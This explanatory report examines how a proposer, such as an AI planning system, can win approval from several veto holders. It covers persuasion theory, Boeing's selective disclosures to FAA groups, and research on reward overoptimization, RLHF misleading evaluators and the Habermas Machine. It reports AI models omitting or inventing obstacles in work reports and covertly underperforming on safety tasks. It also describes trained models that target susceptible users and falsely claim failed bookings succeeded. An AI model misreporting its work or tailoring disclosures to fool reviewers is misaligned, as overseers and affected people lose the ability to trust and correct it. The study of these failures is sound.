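OpenAI has found such omissions in its recent models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on the blog thezvi, quotes the company's safety report on two models from November 2026. They performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work." OpenAI never released another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its problems in testing included failing to disclose accurately what it had and had not done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

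Errors in these reports don't always make the work look better. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, describes how OpenAI researchers saw GPT-6 Astra report obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself when it worked on safety research tasks. One of the researchers, Marcus Williams, said they had no evidence that this behavior was strategic. An omission can mislead a reviewer whatever its cause, so the theory of disclosure still applies, but these findings don't establish that the models were trying to win approval.

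How much a reviewer should trust a report that mentions no problems depends on how often the system leaves problems out. Suppose a system runs into a serious obstacle in 30% of its tasks and fails to mention 10% of those obstacles. When a report mentions no obstacle, there is a 4% chance that the system hit one anyway. If a new version fails to mention 30% of them, that chance rises to 11%, although the reports look the same. A reviewer who learned to trust the old version's reports could notice the change only by checking some of the work directly.

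## Different presentations for different veto holders

A proposer that needs several parties' consent can send each a different report. The city might read about its water supply, the farmers about their canals and the fishing community about the river. Even if every report is accurate, the proposer can choose how thorough to make each one. The benefit to the proposer depends largely on what each party infers from the others' willingness to accept.

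### Separate evidence for each party

*Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) extends Bayesian persuasion, the theory behind the lenient dam study, to a group whose members must all agree. In the model, each party has a "payoff state", which is whether the plan is good or bad for it, and nobody knows these states at the start. A party gains 1 unit if the plan goes ahead and is good for it, loses ℓ units if the plan goes ahead and is bad for it, and gets 0 if anyone refuses. It therefore accepts when it thinks the plan has at least an ℓ/(1 + ℓ) chance of being good for it. A party with a larger ℓ, called its "threshold of doubt", is more demanding.

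As in the dam example, the proposer always wants approval and commits in advance to tests whose design everyone knows. Bardhi and Guo compare two modes of persuasion. In the individual mode, the evidence a party sees depends only on whether the plan is good for that party. In the general mode, it can also depend on whether the plan is good for each of the others.

Suppose a plan has a 30% chance of being good for each of two veto holders, a fishing community and a group of farmers. To approve it, the fishing community (ℓ = 1) needs to be 50% sure that the plan is good for them, and the farmers (ℓ = 3) need to be 75% sure.

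If the two parties' interests coincide, a plan is either good for both or bad for both. The proposer's best test passes every good plan and 1/7 of the bad ones, which leaves the farmers just willing to accept. Both parties then accept with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4, the same as if the farmers held the only veto. The fishing community needs no evidence of its own to approve the plan, because it knows that the farmers will refuse most bad plans. It gains 0.2 units on average, whereas it gained nothing from the lenient dam study, when it held the only veto.

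If the parties' interests are unrelated, the fishing community learns nothing about its own interests from the farmers' acceptance. In the individual mode, the proposer then has to persuade each party as if that party were the only one. It persuades the community 60% of the time, as it did with the dam, and the farmers 40% of the time, so both accept with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

The proposer can do better in the general mode. It can recommend every plan that is good for both parties, 6/7 of those good only for the farmers, 3/7 of those good only for the community, and none that are bad for both. Of the plans it recommends, exactly half are good for the community and three-quarters for the farmers, so both parties accept. The chance of approval is 0.09 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.36.

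| Interests and evidence | Chance that both accept | Community's average gain | Farmers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests coincide | 40% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Unrelated, each sees evidence about its own interests | 24% | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated, evidence draws on both parties' interests | 36% | 0 | 0 |

The improvement from 24% to 36% comes from coordination. With separate tests, the proposer often persuades one party to accept a plan that the other refuses, and so gains nothing. In the general mode, it can limit its misleading recommendations to plans that both parties will accept.

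Bardhi and Guo prove that in the general mode the most demanding parties are always indifferent between accepting and refusing, so on average they gain nothing from the veto. Only the more lenient parties can gain from it. No party learns for certain whether the plan is good for it, and every party sometimes accepts a plan that is bad for it.

### Why the most demanding party may get the best evidence

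One of Bardhi and Guo's examples of the individual mode has three parties whose interests are related but don't coincide. A plan is good for all of them 24% of the time, bad for all of them 72%, and mixed the remaining 4%. The parties stand to lose 41, 40 and 39 units from a bad plan, so each must be about 97.5% sure that a plan is good for it before accepting.

The proposer's best policy gives the most demanding party a perfectly accurate test. The second party's test passes 61% of the plans that are bad for it, and the third party's passes 64%. They accept on such weak evidence because their acceptance matters only if the first party accepts too, and a plan that is good for the first party is nearly always good for them. Bardhi and Guo describe the first party as an "information guard" for the group.

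The proposer could have persuaded the first party with a less accurate test. The proposer gives up some of that party's approvals because the extra accuracy makes the other two parties easier to persuade. The most demanding party is the natural choice for the more accurate test, because its test already has to catch most bad plans. Catching the few that remain loses the proposer few approvals and raises the others' confidence a good deal.

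In general, the individual mode sorts parties into at most three groups. The most demanding ones learn their payoff states fully, the middle ones learn something, and the most lenient ones rubber-stamp the plan. In another example, with losses of 31, 30 and 24, the three parties' tests pass 0.3%, 52% and 100% of the plans that are bad for the party concerned. The third party learns nothing from its own test and always accepts.

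Perfect tests are the best policy only under certain conditions. There must be at least three parties, because the extra accuracy has to influence enough others to be worthwhile. The parties' interests must be related closely enough that one party's acceptance reveals enough about the others' interests, but not so closely that a fairly accurate test is sufficient. The benefit to the proposer can be slight. In the example with losses of 41, 40 and 39, the proposer's best policy wins approval 24.9% of the time, compared with 24.8% for equally accurate tests for all three parties.

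The most demanding party does at least as well in the individual mode as in the general mode, and sometimes better, so it would want a rule that limits each party's evidence to that party's own concerns. The proposer never does worse in the general mode. The more lenient parties may prefer either mode.

Adding a veto holder never helps the proposer in either mode if the other parties' thresholds stay the same, but it may not hurt either. If a third party that needs to be 50% sure joins the farmers and the fishing community, the chance of approval stays at 40% when all three parties' interests coincide. In the individual mode with unrelated interests, it falls from 24% to 14%. These results assume that examining evidence takes no effort or money. Caillaud and Tirole found that when it does, an extra party can help the proposer.

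### Private and public messages

Bardhi and Guo show that under unanimity, a proposer gains nothing by keeping each party's message secret from the others. A party's acceptance makes a difference only if everyone else accepts too, so a rational party decides as if all the others had received favorable messages. Publishing those messages would only tell it what it had already assumed. For the same reason, the proposer does equally well whether the parties vote at the same time or one after another, in any order.

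This result requires each party to know how the proposer designed the other parties' tests, even if it never sees their results. If each party could see only the design of its own test, the proposer in the example with the perfectly accurate test would have a reason to loosen that test slightly. The first party would still accept a plan that passed, and the others wouldn't know about the change. The others would foresee this and no longer treat the first party's acceptance as proof. A perfect test therefore can't be part of an equilibrium when designs are private. The test that passes 0.3% of bad plans still can, because loosening it would risk making the first party suspicious enough to refuse.

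Those parties are still rational and adjust for what they can't see. Parties with false beliefs can do much worse. Suppose the interests of the fishing community and the farmers coincide, and the proposer leads each to believe that the other has examined the plan thoroughly. If both approve it without examining it themselves, every plan passes. The community then loses 0.4 units on average and the farmers lose 1.8, although either could have stopped the plan.

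Parties can also make mistakes by ignoring what the others' decisions imply. Suppose again that their interests are unrelated and the evidence draws on both, and that each party considers only how often its own "accept" messages are right. The proposer can then tell the fishing community to accept every plan that is good for it, including some that the farmers will refuse. Those plans never go ahead, but they make the proposer's messages to the community look reliable. The proposer can use this credibility to raise the chance of approval from 36% to 40%. About 59% of the plans that the community is willing to accept are good for it, but at most 47.5% of those that go ahead are. If the messages were public, the community could tell which plans the farmers would refuse, and the proposer could again get at most a 36% chance of approval.

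### When one refusal is not enough

Secrecy matters far more when a plan can pass despite a single refusal. Bardhi and Guo prove that in that case, a proposer using the general mode can make approval practically certain, even when every party is rational and knows the design.

Suppose the farmers and the fishing community can each approve a plan alone, their interests are unrelated, and each sees only its own message. The proposer tells both to accept almost every plan, good or bad. It tells the farmers to accept and the community to refuse in 1% of cases where the plan is good for both, and in 0.01% of other cases. It reverses these two messages at the same rates. It tells both to refuse in 1% of cases where the plan is bad for both, and in 0.01% of other cases.

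The farmers know that their acceptance matters only if the community refuses. When the proposer tells them to accept and the community to refuse, there is a 93% chance that the plan is good for the farmers, so they accept. The same reasoning leads the community to accept when the messages are reversed. If the proposer tells a party to refuse, its decision matters only if the other party is also refusing, and the plan is then almost certainly bad. Each party is right to follow its message, yet 99.5% of plans pass, and the proposer can get as close to 100% as it likes by making the exceptions rarer. Bardhi and Guo take this as a reason to require unanimity when a proposer communicates privately and its evidence covers everyone's interests, though in the individual mode approval never becomes certain.

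The proposer can also benefit when voters reason less carefully. *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) describes a three-member committee that must decide whether to ban cars on certain days. Two votes are enough, all three members want the same thing, and there is a 30% chance that the ban is beneficial. A public study can again win approval at most 60% of the time. But the government could send an honest economist's findings to one member, chosen at random, and a biased economist's findings to the other two. If the ban is harmful, the honest findings reach a member whose vote the government doesn't need. Approval then rises to 75% if members vote only on their own evidence. Members who considered when their votes matter would refuse to approve the ban, because under this scheme a single vote decides the outcome only when the ban is harmful.

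Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, rule out making near-failures look like good news by requiring that convincing more voters take more favorable evidence overall. In their model of majority voting, private messages still work better for the proposer than public ones. A public study must be favorable enough to convince the last voter needed, which is more than the more easily convinced voters require. Private messages let the proposer avoid giving those voters stronger evidence than they need. The proposer creates several possible winning coalitions, and a voter who belongs to more than one can't tell which has formed.

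### What Boeing told two groups of regulators

The approval of Boeing's 737 MAX is a real case in which a proposer's reviewers ended up with different information. The facts below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing, in which the company accepted the department's statement of facts as true.

Before US airlines could fly the new plane, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether it met safety standards and how much extra training pilots would need. Separate groups within the FAA made these decisions, and separate teams at Boeing gave them information. Boeing wanted the training group to require no more than "Level B" training, which pilots could complete in hours on a computer or tablet. Requiring training in a full-flight simulator would have made the plane less attractive to airlines. Boeing put the cost of simulator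 training at $243.6 million.

The plane had larger engines than its predecessor, which made its nose pitch up in a certain sharp, high-speed turn. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. In June 2015, Boeing told the training group that MCAS could activate only during that turn, which ordinary passenger flights would not include. Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the plane's whole speed range, including the low speeds typical of takeoff and landing. It disclosed this to the officials who judged whether the plane met safety standards, but not to the training group, which provisionally settled on Level B in August 2016 without knowing about the change.

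The omission may have begun as an accident. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, whose team was responsible for informing the training group, seems to have discovered the wider scope during a simulator flight in November 2016. He told a fellow pilot in a chat message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." But the two pilots then kept the discovery from the training group. The chief pilot twice asked the group to delete MCAS from its report, saying the software worked only outside normal flying conditions. The report, published in July 2017, set a Level B requirement and did not mention MCAS. Pilots' manuals and training materials also left it out.

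A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. MCAS activated on both flights. The training group learned of the system's wider scope only after the first crash.

The statement of facts doesn't describe a company-wide plan to tell the two groups different things. The Justice Department found that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. But because the two groups judged different questions using different information, one group's approval was no evidence that the other had understood the software. Sending both groups the same description would probably have revealed the discrepancy.

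The criminal case ended without a conviction. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer prosecution in return for about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In 2024, they decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal and prosecutors later asked to drop the charge. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing again admitted the facts. It agreed to pay a further $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to victims' families, and to invest at least $455 million in compliance and safety. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*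 (2026) reports that he did not think dismissal served the public interest but said he had no authority to refuse it. In March 2026, an appeals court declined to revive the case.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

An AI system can learn to treat people differently without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn positive ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

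When every simulated user rewarded harmful behavior, the models learned it within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, users couldn't see whether a booking had gone through and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim success after a booking had failed.

The researchers then made the conversations about personal problems more realistic by having only some users reward bad advice. Even when 2% did so, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions implied that the susceptible users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when the descriptions left this out.

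Tests that average over many users can easily miss such behavior. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples during training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another AI model veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations, the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

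These experiments show that feedback can teach a model to target people, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice. They involved no real users, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Some later studies have examined manipulation without this kind of training. In the benchmark *CogManip* (2026), researchers instructed models to pursue goals such as steering a user toward a particular option. DeepSeek-V3.2 then relied more on emotional control. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) finds that people's susceptibility depends on the situation. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, and some effects lasted at least a week. If susceptibility varies this way, a proposer might benefit from choosing when to approach a veto holder as well as how.

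Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate its answers. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but can't tailor them to one person. But veto holders can rarely stay anonymous, since the proposer usually has to know whose consent it needs. A planning system may also have years of records showing what each party accepted and refused.

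### How much personalized messages add

Experiments on people suggest that tailoring a message to its reader often adds little. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write messages on four political issues using each participant's demographic and political information. Among 8,587 participants, these messages were persuasive, but not measurably more so than messages written without the information. In a University of Oxford news release (2024), the researchers noted that language models could not always reproduce the opinions of narrow demographic groups, an ability that accurate targeting would seem to require.

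*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customized messages on controversial issues in the United States were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The large UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues detected a small effect. It gave models people's initial attitudes and the reasons for them, and also tried training models on personal data. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point, compared with the 8.3 points models achieved with only the basic instruction.

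Other studies find larger benefits. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes work by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them significantly more than unmatched ones, including in how much they were willing to pay or donate. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that political ads tailored to people's personalities kept their persuasive advantage even when a popup warned about the targeting. Hackenburg and Margetts wrote in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their null result might be a lower bound, since they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

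Tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested an assistant that argued against expert recommendations in a fictional scenario. It persuaded the 407 participants most when it was neutral and did not adapt to the user's context. A proposer that needs everyone's consent has particular reason to avoid a badly aimed message, because one refusal stops the plan.

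One strong message for everybody may therefore work nearly as well as many tailored ones for a proposer trying to change how people feel about a position. But most of these experiments varied how a model argued for the same position, whereas Boeing's two groups of regulators differed in what they knew about the plane. A small benefit from matching a message to someone's age or personality is weak evidence about how much a proposer gains by leaving out the one fact that would make that person refuse.

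The experiments also report average effects, but a proposer can choose which party bears a cost. Suppose a plan has to leave either the city, the farmers or the fishing community 4 units worse off than the status quo. Tailored messages can raise the city's and the farmers' estimates by 1 unit each and the fishing community's by 5. The average increase is about 2.3 units, which would not hide a 4-unit loss. The proposer will put the loss on the fishing community, where the 5-unit increase hides it, and the plan will pass.

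## What optimizing for human and learned approval has shown

The measurements closest to an approval check under optimization pressure come from language models, which developers routinely train to win people's approval. Having a person judge every draft answer would cost too much, so developers train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for a good answer, much as a veto holder's approval is a proxy for an acceptable plan.

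### A score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this optimization can go before it does harm. Tracking people's real preferences throughout would have taken too many human ratings, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. In each pair of answers, they labeled the one this "gold" model scored higher as the preferred answer. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and used the gold model's scores to check whether the answers had improved.

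They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, as when a planning system submits the highest-rated of its drafts. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The researchers measured the amount of optimization by its KL divergence, which describes how far a system's behavior has moved from where it started. It is the average, over the answers the optimized system gives, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If a system now always gives an answer that it used to give once in 100 times, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n.

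Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The score starts at 0, the average for the original model. A larger α makes it rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. Both α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. This illustration uses α = 1 and β = 0.25. It also sets the proxy score equal to d, because in the experiments the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d.

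| Candidates (n) | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The first ten candidates bring most of the benefit. Going from 148 to 60,000 candidates raises the proxy score by more than half but loses a third of the real gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve also peaks, at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at about d = 2.7, with a gold score of 1.36.

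Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because they only shrink the gains from a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, in which optimization produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even after additional length stops helping.

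The gold score climbed higher with larger proxies and with more training data. Proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize more than one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring about capable proposers, but the researchers tried only those two sizes. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy strategically, and that the trends might not hold for systems that could.

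### What newer models and methods changed

These experiments used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which are several generations old. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train a language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Discouraging long answers during training did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

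Optimizing a proxy does not always lower the true score. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues trained agents in small artificial worlds, such as grids with rewards on certain squares, using proxies that differed from the true goal by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true score fell at some point as the agent optimized harder. This percentage depends on how the researchers sampled the goals, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems fail. The paper also gives a more general, geometric explanation. An agent can at first improve both scores, but once it reaches the limits of what is possible, it has to move along them. The direction that still raises the proxy score may then lower the true score, and this is more likely when the two goals differ more.

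More feedback helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they looked for the number of candidates, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. That score grew roughly with √(log M), even when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the comparisons. In some settings log M fitted about as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

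The slow growth has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If the answers' true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the system learns nothing from the comparisons about any other answer. It can then at most find the best of those 2M, whose value averages no more than σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. This ceiling is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much feedback raises it by about 37%. Real answers resemble one another, which should let a proxy learn about answers it has never seen, but the measured growth was still slow.

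In this model, a proxy that used the comparisons perfectly would score each answer at its average true value given the evidence, already shrunk to allow for error. Extra searching would then bring no further gain, but it would never cause a fall. The danger therefore comes from limited information combined with overconfidence in it.

Keeping a system close to its original behavior early in training may not help later. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model with different degrees of caution, then optimized each against the average score of three reward models. On the paper's measure of accumulated damage on math problems, the most cautious version scored 146, and the others scored 43 and 31. This is weak evidence, because three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and because the proxy score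 did not exceed the true one for most of the training.

### When people do the judging

A reward model can fail in ways that a person would notice at once. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval also makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

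In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether the model's work came from before or after training.

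For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues trained one model against a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from public ratings of chatbots. The programming model received a reward when its program passed the two easiest available tests. This rule imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

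| | Questions, specialized reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, and in the first, the evaluators did worse than if they had guessed. Evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained models, using their full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with evidence that looked better. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which some faulty programs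 passed. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model improved, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

In a later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast serious doubt on part of this. They examined the original code and attribute much of the result to major bugs. In the question-answering task, the training setup cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to determine the right answer. When they reran the version with the general reward model, switching to a newer language model and making small changes for realism removed the misleading behavior, though the model still learned little of use. Once they also fixed the bugs, training appeared to improve correctness greatly.

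Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three cases, so the programming result has been neither replicated nor refuted. They also say they don't dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Liang and colleagues provide separate evidence for that claim. They trained a shopping chatbot on customers' immediate ratings, and real customers rated it well but later regretted following its advice.

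The bug may be informative about approval checks. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its approval only by being more persuasive. A planning system is in a similar position when no available plan would benefit all three parties in the river basin. If it must still produce a plan that passes review, the plan can pass only if the reviewers make a mistake. Where good plans exist and the system can find them, optimizing for approval may mostly improve the plans, as it improved the answers after the bug was fixed.

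### A system built to find agreement

The Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements and selects those it predicts people will endorse, is closer to a proposer facing several parties. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). In groups of about five, participants privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They ranked the system's draft statements, criticized the winner, and then ranked revised versions.

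In 75 groups, the system competed with a participant who acted as mediator and could earn a generous bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. Participants chose the system's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and length affected people's ratings. The system still led in endorsement after a correction for length, but the effect of length shows that endorsement depends on more than how well a statement reflects people's views.

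A separate panel of 155 raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', but saw no reliable difference in how fairly the two summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. In an analysis of the wording, the first drafts gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, equal to the minority's average share of the group. The weight rose to 36% after the critiques, so the search for endorsement did not simply serve the majority.

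Participants' own positions moved too. In one set, the share of groups where everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read one another's opinions, without a mediator, did not converge. The initial majority grew in 29–32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20–26%. In two-thirds of discussions, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did.

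A veto is supposed to let each party judge a plan by its own standards, but here the process that sought people's approval also changed what they thought, which makes their approval harder to use as evidence. They may have learned from one another or drifted toward the group's apparent consensus. The researchers found no sign that groups moved toward the majority because the drafts leaned that way, which makes drift somewhat less likely.

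Several safeguards limited what the system could do. It weighted every participant's predicted ranking equally, and its voting rule prevented near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. People made the final choice among the drafts. The researchers screened the questions to avoid harmful discussions. But the system did not check facts, so misinformed opinions could lead to a misinformed statement. Tessler and colleagues advised using it only within a larger process that includes a balanced set of participants.

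The search was also fairly small. Picking the best of 32 drafts by a single score has a KL divergence of about 2.5, below the peak at 4 in the earlier illustration. In a 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues warned that optimizing endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements with little substance. People would also struggle to check whether a statement reflected a thousand opinions. The essay suggests helping them with AI critics or debates, or combining the opinions in stages they can inspect.

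Critics of the Habermas Machine object to its goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) worry about AI assistants that agree with whoever they are talking to, because each person then meets little resistance and real disagreements stay hidden. The paper cites a mathematical result by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia that optimizing a reward model amplifies this tendency if people's ratings already favor agreement. The Habermas Machine avoids one form of the problem by showing everyone in the group the same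 statements, whereas a proposer that meets each veto holder separately could agree with them all.

Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, even if it doesn't match their own view. That defense is reasonable for a group statement but less reassuring for a water plan, because a party can find a plan fair and still lose its livelihood. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes scoring drafts not only on endorsement but also with credit for covering the main groups of opinion and a penalty for leaving out important criticisms. It would also give people an explicit right to veto the result. The added scores are proxies too, so a system could also optimize against them.

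### How far a veto holder resembles a reward model

A proposer can't ask a fishing community to judge thousands of drafts, so it needs a model that predicts what the community will accept. If the predictions are wrong, the community may reject the plan the proposer chooses. Even if they are right, the community may approve a plan because it has misjudged it.

Gao and colleagues used a gold model to stand in for people, so they measured something like the proposer's mistake. Under an approval check, that mistake mostly hurts the proposer. If it optimizes too hard for predicted approval, it will arrive at a plan the community dislikes and will refuse, and the status quo will continue. Wen and colleagues similarly note that outputs that fool only a reward model do less harm, because people can recognize and reject them.

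The community's own mistakes are more dangerous. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out cases where people choose something that only appears to be what they want. Their curve applies to these cases only if we treat the community's estimate of a plan's value as the proxy and the plan's true value as the gold score. The general pattern seems likely to carry over, because people who have learned from ordinary plans will probably judge extraordinary ones less well. The finding that better proxies tolerate more optimization should also carry over, which is a reason to prefer well-informed veto holders. The fitted values of α and β should not carry over, because they describe particular language models.

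Suppose that in the illustration the proxy score is the community's estimate of a plan's value, and a plan passes if that estimate is above the status quo's value of 0.75. The best of four drafts has an average estimate of 0.80, so it would typically pass, but its average true value is only 0.64. With between 7 and about 22,000 drafts, the winner's average true value is at least 0.75. With more drafts than that, it falls below 0.75 again, while the estimate keeps rising. A proposer that stops as soon as a plan can pass avoids the worst of overoptimization, but it may stop before the plan is as good as the status quo.

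Veto holders also make far fewer decisions than a reward model, which makes them harder to predict. A few dozen past votes fall well short of the 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed. But a proposer can also predict veto holders from what it knows about other people. The general reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment was trained on strangers' ratings of unrelated conversations, and training against it still raised the evaluators' approval by 9.4 points. The bugs make that result a poor guide to what models usually learn, but the evaluators did approve more answers. Each decision also matters more under a veto. One careless rating does little damage in training, which averages over thousands of judgments, but one mistaken acceptance could fix a river's allocation for 30 years.

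Wen and colleagues' evaluators had only a few minutes and could not consult anyone, so how often they accepted wrong outputs is more relevant to hurried veto holders than to careful ones.

Learning between rounds should help as well. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of collecting fresh feedback and retraining the proxy k times during optimization. If each stage covered a distance of d/k and α and β stayed the same, the final gold score under reinforcement learning would rise by βd log k. At the peak of the curve with α = 1 and β = 0.5, splitting the training into two stages would raise the score from 1.36 to 2.30. These gains are calculated rather than measured, and the formula can't hold for ever larger k. Fresh feedback also doesn't reduce the random errors that α reflects.

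Experiments with the Habermas Machine give some direct evidence that critiquing drafts is worthwhile. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. In a further experiment, they ranked revisions that took account of their critiques above revisions that ignored them, so they weren't only responding to having a second draft. A veto holder's objections could improve a water plan in the same way. But the proposer could also use those objections to make a fault harder to see, and we couldn't tell from a higher approval score which it had done.

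## Whether adding more veto holders protects

An additional veto holder may notice a flaw that the others miss. Suppose each party misses 10% of the flaws in a water plan that would harm every party, and would refuse the plan if it noticed one. If the parties' mistakes are independent, two veto holders both miss one such flaw in 100, and five all miss one in 100,000.

Now suppose that 5% of flaws are invisible to everyone, perhaps because nobody has modeled the aquifer, and that each veto holder still misses 10% of flaws in total. Five veto holders would then let through slightly more than 5% of flaws, and so would fifty. Extra veto holders are very good at catching individual errors, but they can't catch shared errors, which all of them make on the same proposal.

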